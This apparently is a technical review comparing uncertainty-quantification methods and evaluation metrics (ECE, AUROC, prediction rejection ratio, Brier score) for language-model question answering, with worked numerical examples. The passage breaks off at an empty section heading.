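# Benchmarks of uncertainty quantification for language-model question answering: information-based and verbalised methods compared

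## Uncertainty scores for answers from language models

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) gives each of a language model's answers a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so readers can learn little from the wording alone about which answers to trust. Some UQ methods compute a score from the probabilities the model used while writing the answer. Others ask the model how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Researchers compare these scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, but the results conflict. On multiple-choice questions, some comparisons favour the model's probabilities and others favour its stated confidence.

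### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the following position. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

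Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2, and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens, such as "The", which could start a full sentence. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a second run may produce "Sydney". Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

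A language model's answer is harder to score than the output of an ordinary classifier. A program that sorts photographs into ten kinds produces ten probabilities, and the largest can serve as its confidence. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a language model produces a new distribution at every step, over a space of possible answers with no practical limit. The same answer can also be worded in different ways, and the model divides its probability between them. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". A low probability can therefore reflect doubt about the fact or only about the phrasing.

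Models also differ in their training. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. They then train it to follow instructions, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use in chatbots. A reasoning model has had additional training to reason at length before it answers, so a one-word answer may follow pages of working.

The type of model limits the choice of score. A base model supplies token probabilities, but it has not been trained to answer questions such as "how sure are you?" Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, ran the measures that need token probabilities on the base versions of two models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. They tested stated confidence on the instruction-tuned versions of the same models and on GPT-4o-mini. Differences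 between the two kinds of score can therefore reflect differences between the models. Reasoning also complicates scoring, because different chains of reasoning may end in different answers or reach the same answer by inconsistent steps. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, test answer-only generation separately from generation with reasoning.

### What the score is for

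The simplest use of an uncertainty score is abstention. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the user an answer only if its confidence in that answer reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise returns "I do not know". The system could instead send low-confidence questions to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical system that flags uncertain diagnoses for a specialist.

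A system can also show the answer and warn the user. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that names the wrong winner of the 2022 NBA Finals but hedges with "I think", which may prompt the user to check. Abstention and referral only require that wrong answers tend to get worse scores than right ones. A warning that gives an answer an 80% chance of being right must meet a stricter requirement, that about four in five such answers are right.

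Uncertainty quantification appeals to developers partly because it needs no external source of facts. Fact-checking tools usually depend on knowledge bases, which are incomplete, and Vashurin and colleagues consider it infeasible to build an external checker for every possible task. However, a score built from the model's own behaviour can share the model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which the sampled answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, agreed with one another but were wrong, so a score based on agreement would not flag the error.

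### Uncertainty about a question and confidence in an answer

Much of the literature treats "uncertainty" and "confidence" as opposites on one scale. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin and Trivedi (2023) distinguished uncertainty, the "dispersion" of the answers a model might give to a fixed question, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. Liu and colleagues write uncertainty as U(x), a function of the question x alone, and confidence as C(x, s), a function of the question and the answer s.

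A model can be equally confident in its leading answers to two questions but more uncertain about one question than the other. Suppose it gives the four options of one question the probabilities 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and those of another 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0. Its confidence in the leading option is 0.55 both times, but the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is about 1.7 bits for the first question and 1.0 for the second. Low uncertainty can also occur with low confidence. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, the entropy is only about 0.3 bits, but if random sampling picks the unlikely answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.05. Liu and colleagues note that this combination is more common in text generation than in classification, because models typically sample their text.

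Researchers do not yet agree on how to use the two words. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* treats them as mostly interchangeable. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them and prefers "uncertainty" because existing work mainly pools several responses.

Benchmarks mark individual answers as right or wrong, so researchers who evaluate a question-level uncertainty score must first choose an answer to pair with it. Xia and colleagues report that some researchers use the most frequent answer among the samples, while others generate one extra answer at a low temperature, a setting that makes sampling less random. The same score can look better or worse depending on that choice.

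### Where the uncertainty comes from

Statisticians also sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the problem itself, and more training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle supply. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* illustrates the aleatoric kind with tomorrow's temperature and the epistemic kind with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini gave that digit as 6, but it is 5. Ambiguous questions are a common source of aleatoric uncertainty in question answering. An example from Liu and colleagues, "What is the capital of this country?", has no single answer without more context.

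The classical way to separate the two treats the model's parameters θ as uncertain and splits the total entropy of the answer y to a question x:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

The expected entropy E[H(y | x, θ)] represents aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that would remain on average if one knew the right parameters. The mutual information I(y; θ | x) represents epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the answer depends on which plausible parameters one picks.

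Uncertainty in a language model is hard to split into irreducible noise and missing knowledge. The formula requires a probability distribution over the model's parameters, which Liang and colleagues observe cannot be approximated because the parameters are too numerous and often inaccessible. Huang and colleagues add that researchers can rarely check whether a given fact lies outside what a model learned, because the training data are unknown or too vast to search. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also move. Two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate once a second feature is available, in which case what looked like irreducible noise was missing knowledge. Ou and colleagues call the division too crude for language models and instead trace uncertainty to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure.

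Most scores in the benchmarks do not try to separate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by a question with several good answers. When a model spreads its probability evenly over two answers, the score is the same whether the model does not know the fact or both answers are good.

### Formats of question

In a multiple-choice question, such as "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun? A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars, D. Earth", the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. The reply can be a single token, so different wordings of the same answer are rarely a problem. MMLU, a large collection of such questions across many subjects, is a standard test. A yes/no question, such as "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", has only two possible answers, so a blind guess is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when there are four options.

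When a question calls for a short free-text answer, the model chooses the wording, so the marking has to accept different correct answers. For example, "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" are both right for "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Vashurin and colleagues use two datasets of this kind: TriviaQA, which poses trivia questions without accompanying text, and CoQA, which poses a series of questions in conversation. The reference answers in these datasets average about four tokens.

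A worked solution is much longer than a bare answer. For example, "Pens come in packs of 6 at 3 dollars a pack. What do 24 pens cost?" calls for a line or two of arithmetic before the answer, 12 dollars. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reference solutions average about 129 tokens, and the final number takes up only a few of them. The probability of the whole text therefore depends mostly on the working.

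### Families of methods

Information-based measures use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, without prompting the model again. They need white-box access, meaning access to a model's probabilities or internal states, and most add little computation to generating the answer. Some commercial services release token probabilities but nothing else from inside the model, and Kang and colleagues call this middle level "gray-box".

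Verbalised confidence is a confidence level that the model generates as part of its output, as a number or in words. It requires only black-box access, meaning access to the output text. The model can generate it along with the answer, which takes a few extra tokens, or in response to a follow-up prompt, which takes a second exchange.

Sampling-based measures compare several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Many of them need only the text of the answers. The computation required grows with the number of answers, mainly because running the model again takes far more computation than comparing the results. According to Kang and colleagues, using more samples makes the score more stable.

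Density-based measures count a question as uncertain when its internal representation in the model falls far outside the region occupied by the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, measures how far a point lies from the average of the examples, adjusted for how widely they scatter in each direction. Such measures need little computation once fitted, but they require both internal states and training examples. Other researchers train a small classifier on the internal states to predict errors, which requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

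### One method, several families

These families overlap, and surveys divide them differently. P(True) is the hardest method to classify. After answering a question, the model is shown its answer and asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it gives to the token "True". The method resembles verbalised confidence because the model judges itself, but it also resembles information-based measures because the score comes from token probabilities.

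| Source | Family that includes P(True) | Family that includes verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vashurin and colleagues | Reflexive | Reflexive |
| Kang and colleagues | Self-checking | Self-checking |
| Xia and colleagues | Latent information | Verbalizing |
| Liang and colleagues | Distributional (token probabilities) | Semantical (meanings) |
| Ou and colleagues | Single-pass | Single-pass |

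Some rows agree less than they appear to. Ou and colleagues sort methods by how they arrive at an estimate, and their single-pass family covers methods that can score an answer from one generation without changing the model. This includes both ordinary token probabilities and the two kinds of self-assessment, so an average over the family could not show whether probabilities outperform stated confidence. The papers also classify semantic entropy differently. This method groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Vashurin and colleagues place it under sample diversity, Xia and colleagues under semantic clustering, and Kang and colleagues under both token probability and output consistency.

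Papers disagree on whether P(True) requires white-box access to the model. Liu and colleagues list it as white-box, Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, and Vashurin and colleagues include a version of each. The white-box label fits the usual definition better, since the score is a token probability. With access only to the model's text, one would have to estimate that probability, for example by repeating the question and counting the replies.

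How methods are classified can change the conclusions drawn about a whole family of them. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests on base models, P(True) was in most cases no better than random, which they suggest may be because the models were too small to judge their own knowledge. They group P(True) with methods that ask the model about itself, so the result is evidence against that family, whereas under Xia and colleagues' classification it would be evidence against methods that read the model's probabilities.

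## Measuring how good an uncertainty score is

Benchmarks grade uncertainty scores on two properties, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of answers that are right, which is necessary for a warning that states a percentage. Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, and it is enough for deciding when to abstain. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, stress that neither property guarantees the other.

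Two examples show that a score can match a model's accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. In the first, the flat score, a model answers ten questions, gets nine right and reports a confidence of 0.9 every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but doesn't help a user find the wrong answer. In the second, the split score, a model gets seven of ten questions right and assigns 0.6 to each right answer and 0.5 to each wrong one. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 separates right from wrong perfectly, but the scores are poor estimates of accuracy, because answers at 0.6 are always right and answers at 0.5 are always wrong.

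### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right, and conf(b) their average confidence. A lower ECE is better. The flat score puts all ten answers in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.9, so its ECE is 0. The split score has seven answers with a gap of 0.4 and three with a gap of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43.

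A calibration plot shows the same information by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a well-calibrated score lie on the diagonal.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) used ten equal-width bins to compare four kinds of score on a small Llama model. With only two bins, one for confidences below 0.5 and one for the rest, all ten answers of the split score would fall in the upper bin. The split score is too low for the right answers and too high for the wrong ones, and these errors would partly cancel, giving an ECE of 0.13. Equal-width bins can also contain very few answers, which makes their accuracy noisy. Lamb and colleagues therefore report adaptive calibration error, which uses the same formula but puts an equal number of answers in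 each bin.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. The split score has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, all in the correct order, so its AUROC is 1. The flat score has nine pairs, all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5.

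The full name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", describes an equivalent way to calculate the measure. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold falls.

The rule for ties matters when a score takes only a few values, such as when verbalised confidences are round percentages. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) gives the AUROC formula with only a strict comparison, so a score that is the same for every answer would get an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5.

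### Accuracy-rejection curves and the prediction rejection ratio

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how a system would perform if it declined to answer its most uncertain questions. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rejecting the k most uncertain of n answers and computing the accuracy of the rest, for every k from 0 to n − 1. The area under the curve is roughly the average of these accuracies. Papers abbreviate it as AUARC or AURAC. Some instead report the area under the corresponding error curve, AURC, which Liang and colleagues note is one minus AUARC.

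This area depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. For the split score, accuracy climbs from 0.70 to 1 after three rejections, and the area is 0.94. The flat score does not rank the answers, so expected accuracy stays at 0.9 however many are rejected, and the area is 0.90. A perfect ranking and a useless one thus get similar areas. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, reports each model's original accuracy beside the area so that readers can see what the score adds.

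The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), the main metric of Vashurin and colleagues, builds this correction into the number:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A_score is the area under the curve for the score being graded, A_random is the area for rejection in random order, and A_oracle is the area for an ideal ranking that rejects the worst answers first. The flat score gets 0 and the split score gets 1. A score that does worse than random rejection gets a negative PRR.

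### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Over many answers, a model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right. Lamb and colleagues give a standard decomposition of the score into three parts:

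Brier = miscalibration + outcome variance − resolution

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and the actual chance of being right. Outcome variance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, so it does not depend on the uncertainty score. Resolution measures how well the score separates answers with different chances of being right, and is closely related to discrimination.

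The flat score has a Brier score of 0 + 0.09 − 0 = 0.09. The split score has a Brier score of 0.187 + 0.21 − 0.21 = 0.187, which is worse, even though only the split score can be used to find errors. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a low Brier score by reporting 0.9 for every answer.

| Metric | Flat score | Split score | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answers | 0.90 | 0.70 | – |
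| ECE | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Area under accuracy-rejection curve | 0.90 | 0.94 | depends on accuracy |
| PRR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0 |

The Brier score can be useful for tuning because it combines both properties. Lamb and colleagues chose their settings by Brier score, since a search that optimises only calibration can end in a degenerate solution.

### Rescaling raw scores

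ECE compares a score with the share of answers that are correct, so the score must lie between 0 and 1. Stated percentages do, but many information-based measures do not. Entropy and perplexity, for example, can be far above 1. Maximum sequence probability (MSP), the probability of the generated answer, lies between 0 and 1 but shrinks with every token. If each token of a 129-token solution has a probability of 0.95, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.001, even if the reasoning is sound.

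Some researchers leave such measures out. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, tested only scores that already lie between 0 and 1, which excluded perplexity, token entropy and six other information-based measures. Others rescale the raw values. Hobelsberger and colleagues took U, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, cut off extreme values at the 98th percentile q, and applied min-max scaling:

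C = 1 − (U − U_min) / (q − U_min)

The most probable answer in the set gets a confidence of 1, and the least probable 2% get 0. The minimum and the percentile come from the evaluation set itself, so an answer's confidence depends on which other questions the set contains.

Rescaling can greatly change a score's ECE without changing its AUROC. Under plain min-max scaling, the split score's 0.6 becomes 1 and its 0.5 becomes 0. Its ECE falls from 0.43 to 0, but its AUROC stays at 1 because the order of the answers doesn't change. Rescaling can also make ECE worse. Ten right answers with probabilities evenly spaced from 0.90 to 0.99 have an ECE of 0.055. Min-max scaling spreads those probabilities from 0 to 1, which raises the ECE to 0.5.

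The choice of scaling can affect whether an information-based score or a verbalised confidence has the lower ECE. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Hobelsberger and colleagues report an ECE of 0.203 for rescaled MSP and 0.183 for a single stated confidence. The rescaled MSP averaged 58.7%, while 79.0% of the answers were correct, and this gap accounts for its entire ECE. A different scaling would have changed the average and could have made MSP look better calibrated than the stated confidence. MSP had the higher AUROC, 0.673 to 0.646, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the answers could change that.

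Vashurin and colleagues fit the scaling on held-out questions and compare four methods. Linear scaling is a form of min-max scaling. Quantile scaling sets an answer's confidence to the share of held-out answers that were more uncertain. Both ignore the quality of the answers. Quantile scaling, for example, produces an average confidence of about 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time would have an ECE of at least about 0.4.

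The other two methods, called performance-calibrated confidence, use the marks on the held-out answers. The binned version groups those answers by uncertainty and gives a new answer the average quality of its group. The isotonic version fits a decreasing piecewise-linear curve that predicts quality from uncertainty. For almost all the scores tested, both versions matched answer quality more closely than linear or quantile scaling, as measured by mean squared error. The isotonic version also preserved the ranking, and for nearly every score it changed PRR by no more than 0.001. Binning can reorder answers, and it lowered the PRR of one sampling-based measure by 0.375 and raised that of P(True) by 0.784. P(True) probably improved because it had often ranked bad answers as more certain than good ones, and binning reversed the order.

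Isotonic rescaling needs answers already marked correct or incorrect, whereas a model can state a confidence without them. If researchers rescale the probabilities but not the stated confidence, part of any difference in ECE comes from the rescaling, so it would be fairer to rescale both.

On multiple-choice questions, researchers often also rescale confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the option letters. This can change how answers rank by confidence, because the total differs between questions. If one question's letters total 0.4 and the chosen letter has 0.3, its confidence becomes 0.75, so it ranks above a letter with 0.5 on a question where the total is 1. The effect can be large for base models. In tests by Müller and colleagues, these models initially gave the four letters only 24% of the probability on average, under the prompt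 the researchers went on to use. They found that dividing by the total made the confidences much better calibrated.

### When ECE follows accuracy

Müller and colleagues argue that ECE becomes misleading when a model's confidences bunch together. If nearly all the answers fall in the top bin, ECE measures little more than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. A model that always reports 0.95 has an ECE of 0.35 on questions it gets right 60% of the time and 0 on questions it gets right 95% of the time. In both cases, its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

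Two calibration plots from the paper's results show how ECE can mislead. In one, accuracy clearly rises with confidence. In the other, confidence has no meaningful relationship with correctness, yet the ECE is lower. The AUROC is only slightly lower in the second plot, so readers could not have learned much about the problem from AUROC either. The paper recommends using ECE only alongside calibration plots and other summary metrics. Its tables include AUROC and a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the bins.

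Hobelsberger and colleagues found the same pattern. When they asked the model once for an answer and a confidence, its average confidence was 98.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 97.6% on SQuAD, where the answer appears in a supplied passage. Discrimination was close to chance on both, with AUROCs of 0.548 and 0.573. But the ECE was higher on GSM8K (0.335) than on SQuAD (0.124), mainly because the model answered 65% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 87% on SQuAD.

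More accurate models can have higher ECE. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports that they tended to, with an average correlation of 0.760 between accuracy and ECE across models. One possible explanation is that higher accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is too low, although it narrows the gap when confidence is too high. In the same study, the correlation between ECE and AUROC across models was only −0.147, so a model's ECE was of little use for predicting its discrimination.

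Müller and colleagues describe a model with a deceptively low ECE as "poorly calibrated at the instance level". But by the usual definition, a model that always reports 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is well calibrated, although its score doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. Their argument is therefore stronger against using ECE alone to measure whether a score can find errors than against using it to measure calibration.

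### Criticisms of AUROC and rejection metrics

AUROC requires every answer to be marked right or wrong. Free-text answers often get a graded quality score instead, so researchers must choose a cut-off between right and wrong. Vashurin and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary and makes results from different papers incomparable. PRR needs no cut-off because it can average the graded scores directly. The objection matters little for multiple-choice questions, where an answer either matches the key or does not.

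Random marking errors also change the measured AUROC unless it is exactly 0.5, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows.

Liang and colleagues note that some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse. If the aim is to find errors, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the score flags. But the chance level of AUPRC equals the share of wrong answers, so it differs between datasets. In a test by Vashurin and colleagues on claims in generated biographies, MSP had an AUPRC of 0.33 for one English model and 0.74 for a Russian one, largely because 58.6% of the Russian claims were unsupported, compared with 20.5% of the English ones. AUROC was lower for the Russian model, at 0.59 against 0.65.

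AUROC and the area under a rejection curve both average over many possible thresholds, but a working system uses only one. Coverage at a fixed accuracy instead measures the share of questions a system can answer while keeping its accuracy at, for example, 95%. However, the result applies only to the chosen accuracy level.

Vashurin and colleagues report PRR for rejection rates up to 50%, so the order of answers within the more confident half doesn't affect the score. Suppose two of ten answers are wrong, and one of them is the most uncertain answer in both of two rankings. The other is the sixth most uncertain in the first ranking and the least uncertain in the second. Rejecting up to five answers gives the same accuracies with both rankings, so both have a PRR of about 0.29. Over the whole curve, the first ranking has a PRR of 0.62 and the second has −0.61, because its most certain answer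 is wrong.

One reason to stop at 50% is that the far end of the curve depends on very few answers. Another is that many systems would be of little use if they declined most questions. Still, high rejection rates occur in practice. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a score that combines MSP with agreement between samples, and kept only answers with a confidence above 0.8. On GSM8K this raised accuracy from 68% to 89% but kept only 194 of 500 answers, and on BoolQ it kept 164 of 500. Some improvements also appear mainly at that end of the curve. Lamb and colleagues adjusted the temperature of their models to improve confidence, and on TriviaQA this helped mostly at high rejection rates, where it reduced the most overconfident errors.

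Researchers also disagree about which property matters most. Xia and colleagues grade methods by AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and cite established practice to justify emphasising discrimination. Lamb and colleagues reply that measuring discrimination alone is an incomplete and possibly misleading way to assess reliability. Müller and colleagues similarly criticise the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues as devoted exclusively to abstention and PRR. This is an overstatement, because the benchmark also includes the tests of rescaled confidence described above.

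### Combining results from different studies

The metrics have different scales, and no general formula converts one into another, so a PRR of 0.4 cannot be averaged with an AUROC of 0.7. Even two PRRs are not directly comparable if they stop at different rejection rates or use different measures of quality. The choice of metric also affects which methods researchers include. A study of calibration may omit perplexity because it would need rescaling, while a study of PRR can test it as it is.

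The best method can change with the metric even on a single dataset, so counting how many studies each method wins does not solve the problem of comparing them. On TriviaQA, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that MSP tied for the highest AUROC, at 0.841, while agreement between samples had the lowest ECE, at 0.134 compared with 0.147 for MSP. The answers also differed, with 61% correct in the MSP test and 51% in the agreement test, so part of the difference in ECE may come from accuracy.

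A sound comparison across studies requires each answer's uncertainty score and correctness mark, which let anyone compute the metric they need. Müller and colleagues have released the raw scores from their benchmark.

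## Uncertainty read from the model's probabilities

Information-based measures turn the token probabilities behind an answer into a single number. The simplest uses maximum sequence probability (MSP). For a question x and an answer y of L tokens, with y_<l standing for the tokens before position l, the formulas are:

P(y | x) = Π_l P(y_l | y_<l, x)

U_MSP = 1 − P(y | x)

Despite its name, MSP is not always the probability of the most probable answer, because even greedy decoding can miss a more probable answer that begins with a less probable token.

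Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × log P(y | x))

It equals 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and rises as the tokens become less probable. MSP and perplexity use only the tokens that the model wrote. Mean token entropy also takes account of the alternatives at each position:

Mean token entropy = (1/L) × Σ_l H_l, where H_l = −Σ_v p_l(v) log p_l(v)

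Here p_l(v) is the probability of token v at position l, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each option letter at the point where the answer begins. This is the option's label probability, and it is often divided by the total for all the option letters. The similarly named "LabelProb" in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues is instead the share of sampled answers that match the most common one.

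### A question with four options

Suppose a model answers two multiple-choice questions, each with a single letter. On the first, where it is uncertain, it gives the four letters probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. On the second, where the answer is clear, it gives one letter 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

| Measure | Doubtful question | Clear question |
|---|---|---|
| MSP uncertainty | 0.45 | 0.03 |
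| Perplexity | 1.82 | 1.03 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.07 | 0.17 |

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and its maximum for four options is about 1.39. All three measures rank the doubtful question as more uncertain. For one-token answers, MSP and perplexity always rank questions the same way, because perplexity is then one divided by the token's probability. Entropy can rank them differently, since it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

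The measures can perform differently even on multiple-choice questions. In tests by Vashurin and colleagues on MMLU, the base version of Mistral 7B had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.47 with both MSP and perplexity, and 0.45 with mean token entropy. Stable LM 2 12B had a PRR of 0.52 with MSP, 0.41 with perplexity and 0.08 with mean token entropy. MSP and perplexity give the same PRR when every output is one token long, so some of Stable LM's outputs must have continued past the answer letter. Uncertainty about those extra tokens, which is unrelated to the choice of option, may also explain the low PRR for entropy.

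### Longer answers

MSP shrinks with every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an MSP of 0.35, which makes the answer look doubtful even though the model was fairly sure of each token. Perplexity is 1.11 however many such tokens the answer has.

Averaging has the opposite weakness, because it can hide uncertainty about one important token. In a 100-token answer where 99 tokens are certain and one, a date, has a probability of 0.35, MSP is 0.35 but perplexity is only 1.01. Neither measure shows where the uncertainty lies or whether it matters.

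Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to count only the doubts that affect meaning. At each position it takes the most probable alternative tokens and substitutes each one into the text. A second model, trained for natural language inference, then judges whether the altered text agrees with the original, contradicts it or does neither. The score compares the first two groups:

CCP(y_l) = (probability of tokens that agree) / (probability of tokens that agree or contradict)

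U_CCP = 1 − Π_l CCP(y_l)

Suppose a model writes "The bridge is closed", and the candidates for the last word are "closed" (0.5), "shut" (0.3), "open" (0.1) and "old" (0.1). "Shut" means the same as "closed" and "open" contradicts it. "Old" does neither, so the calculation excludes it. CCP for that word is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, while its plain probability is 0.5. CCP for a whole answer is the product of these word values, so it also shrinks as answers get longer.

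Vashurin and colleagues grouped their results by output length, pooling question answering with translation and summarisation. MSP and perplexity both had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for outputs longer than 210. Between 139 and 210 characters, perplexity scored 0.27 and MSP 0.38, so perplexity's correction for length did not help. CCP was weaker than both on the shortest outputs (0.59) but stronger on those of 139 to 210 characters (0.50). The mix of tasks also changes with length, so length may not explain the whole decline.

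### Probability outside the option letters

Dividing by the total for the letters hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.055, 0.030, 0.010 and 0.005, and other tokens share the remaining 0.90. After the division, the letters have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the same as in the doubtful question above.

Whether this loses useful information depends on the other tokens. If they begin replies such as "None of these" or "I am not sure", the raw probabilities indicate doubt. If they begin a full sentence, or the text of an option instead of its letter, the missing 0.90 reflects only the format of the reply.

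Müller and colleagues expected that the raw probabilities of the answer letters might reflect general uncertainty, but found that their total depended more on whether a model recognised the answer format. They tried four prompts. With the detailed prompt, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the letters, compared with 24% for base models. With a plainer prompt ending in "The correct answer is", the instruction-tuned models' share fell to 36% and the base models' share rose to 59%. Uncertainty about the facts cannot explain these changes, because the questions were the same for every prompt.

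The researchers kept the detailed prompt because it had the highest average across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Two of the other three prompts suited base models better, so the main comparison put those models at some disadvantage.

### Preferences for particular letters

Label probabilities also reflect biases unrelated to the content of the options. Müller and colleagues describe positional bias, such as a tendency to choose whichever option is labelled A, and selection bias, which arises from token frequency in the training data or from formatting.

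A model with no information about a four-option question should give each letter a probability of 0.25. If a bias doubles the weight of A, the probabilities become 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others. MSP uncertainty falls from 0.75 to 0.60 although the model has no more information about the answer. If the correct option is equally likely to be at any letter, A is right only 25% of the time, so a confidence of 0.40 is too high. The same bias can also obscure information the model does have. If the unbiased probabilities would be 0.40 for C and 0.20 for each of the others, doubling the weight of A produces a tie between A and C at 0.33.

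One remedy is to ask the question four times, with each option under a different letter each time, and average the probabilities by option. In the first example, every option then averages 0.25, as it should, but the method takes four times the computation. Müller and colleagues used a check that needs less computation. They added up each model's probabilities for each letter over all the questions and compared the totals with how often each letter was correct. This check would reveal a general preference for A, but not preferences that differ between questions and cancel out overall.

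### What later training does to the probabilities

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the label probabilities of the base model with those of the version trained further to follow instructions. According to Müller and colleagues, the base model was well calibrated and the further-trained version was much less so. Many researchers have since assumed that the same is true of other language models.

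Calibration can also differ greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with similar probabilities from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of a training stage, because the two models also differ in other ways.

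*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the Mistral 7B base model with two models built on it. The first had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The second also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

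The paper attributes the difference to the training objectives. Base training and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which a model minimises by predicting the true probabilities. If 70% of texts continue in a certain way, the best prediction for that continuation is 0.7. DPO instead rewards a model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, which gives it no incentive to predict the true probabilities. The evidence fits this explanation, but it comes from one small lineage and concerns the meanings of answers rather than the probabilities of option letters.

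### The label-probability experiment

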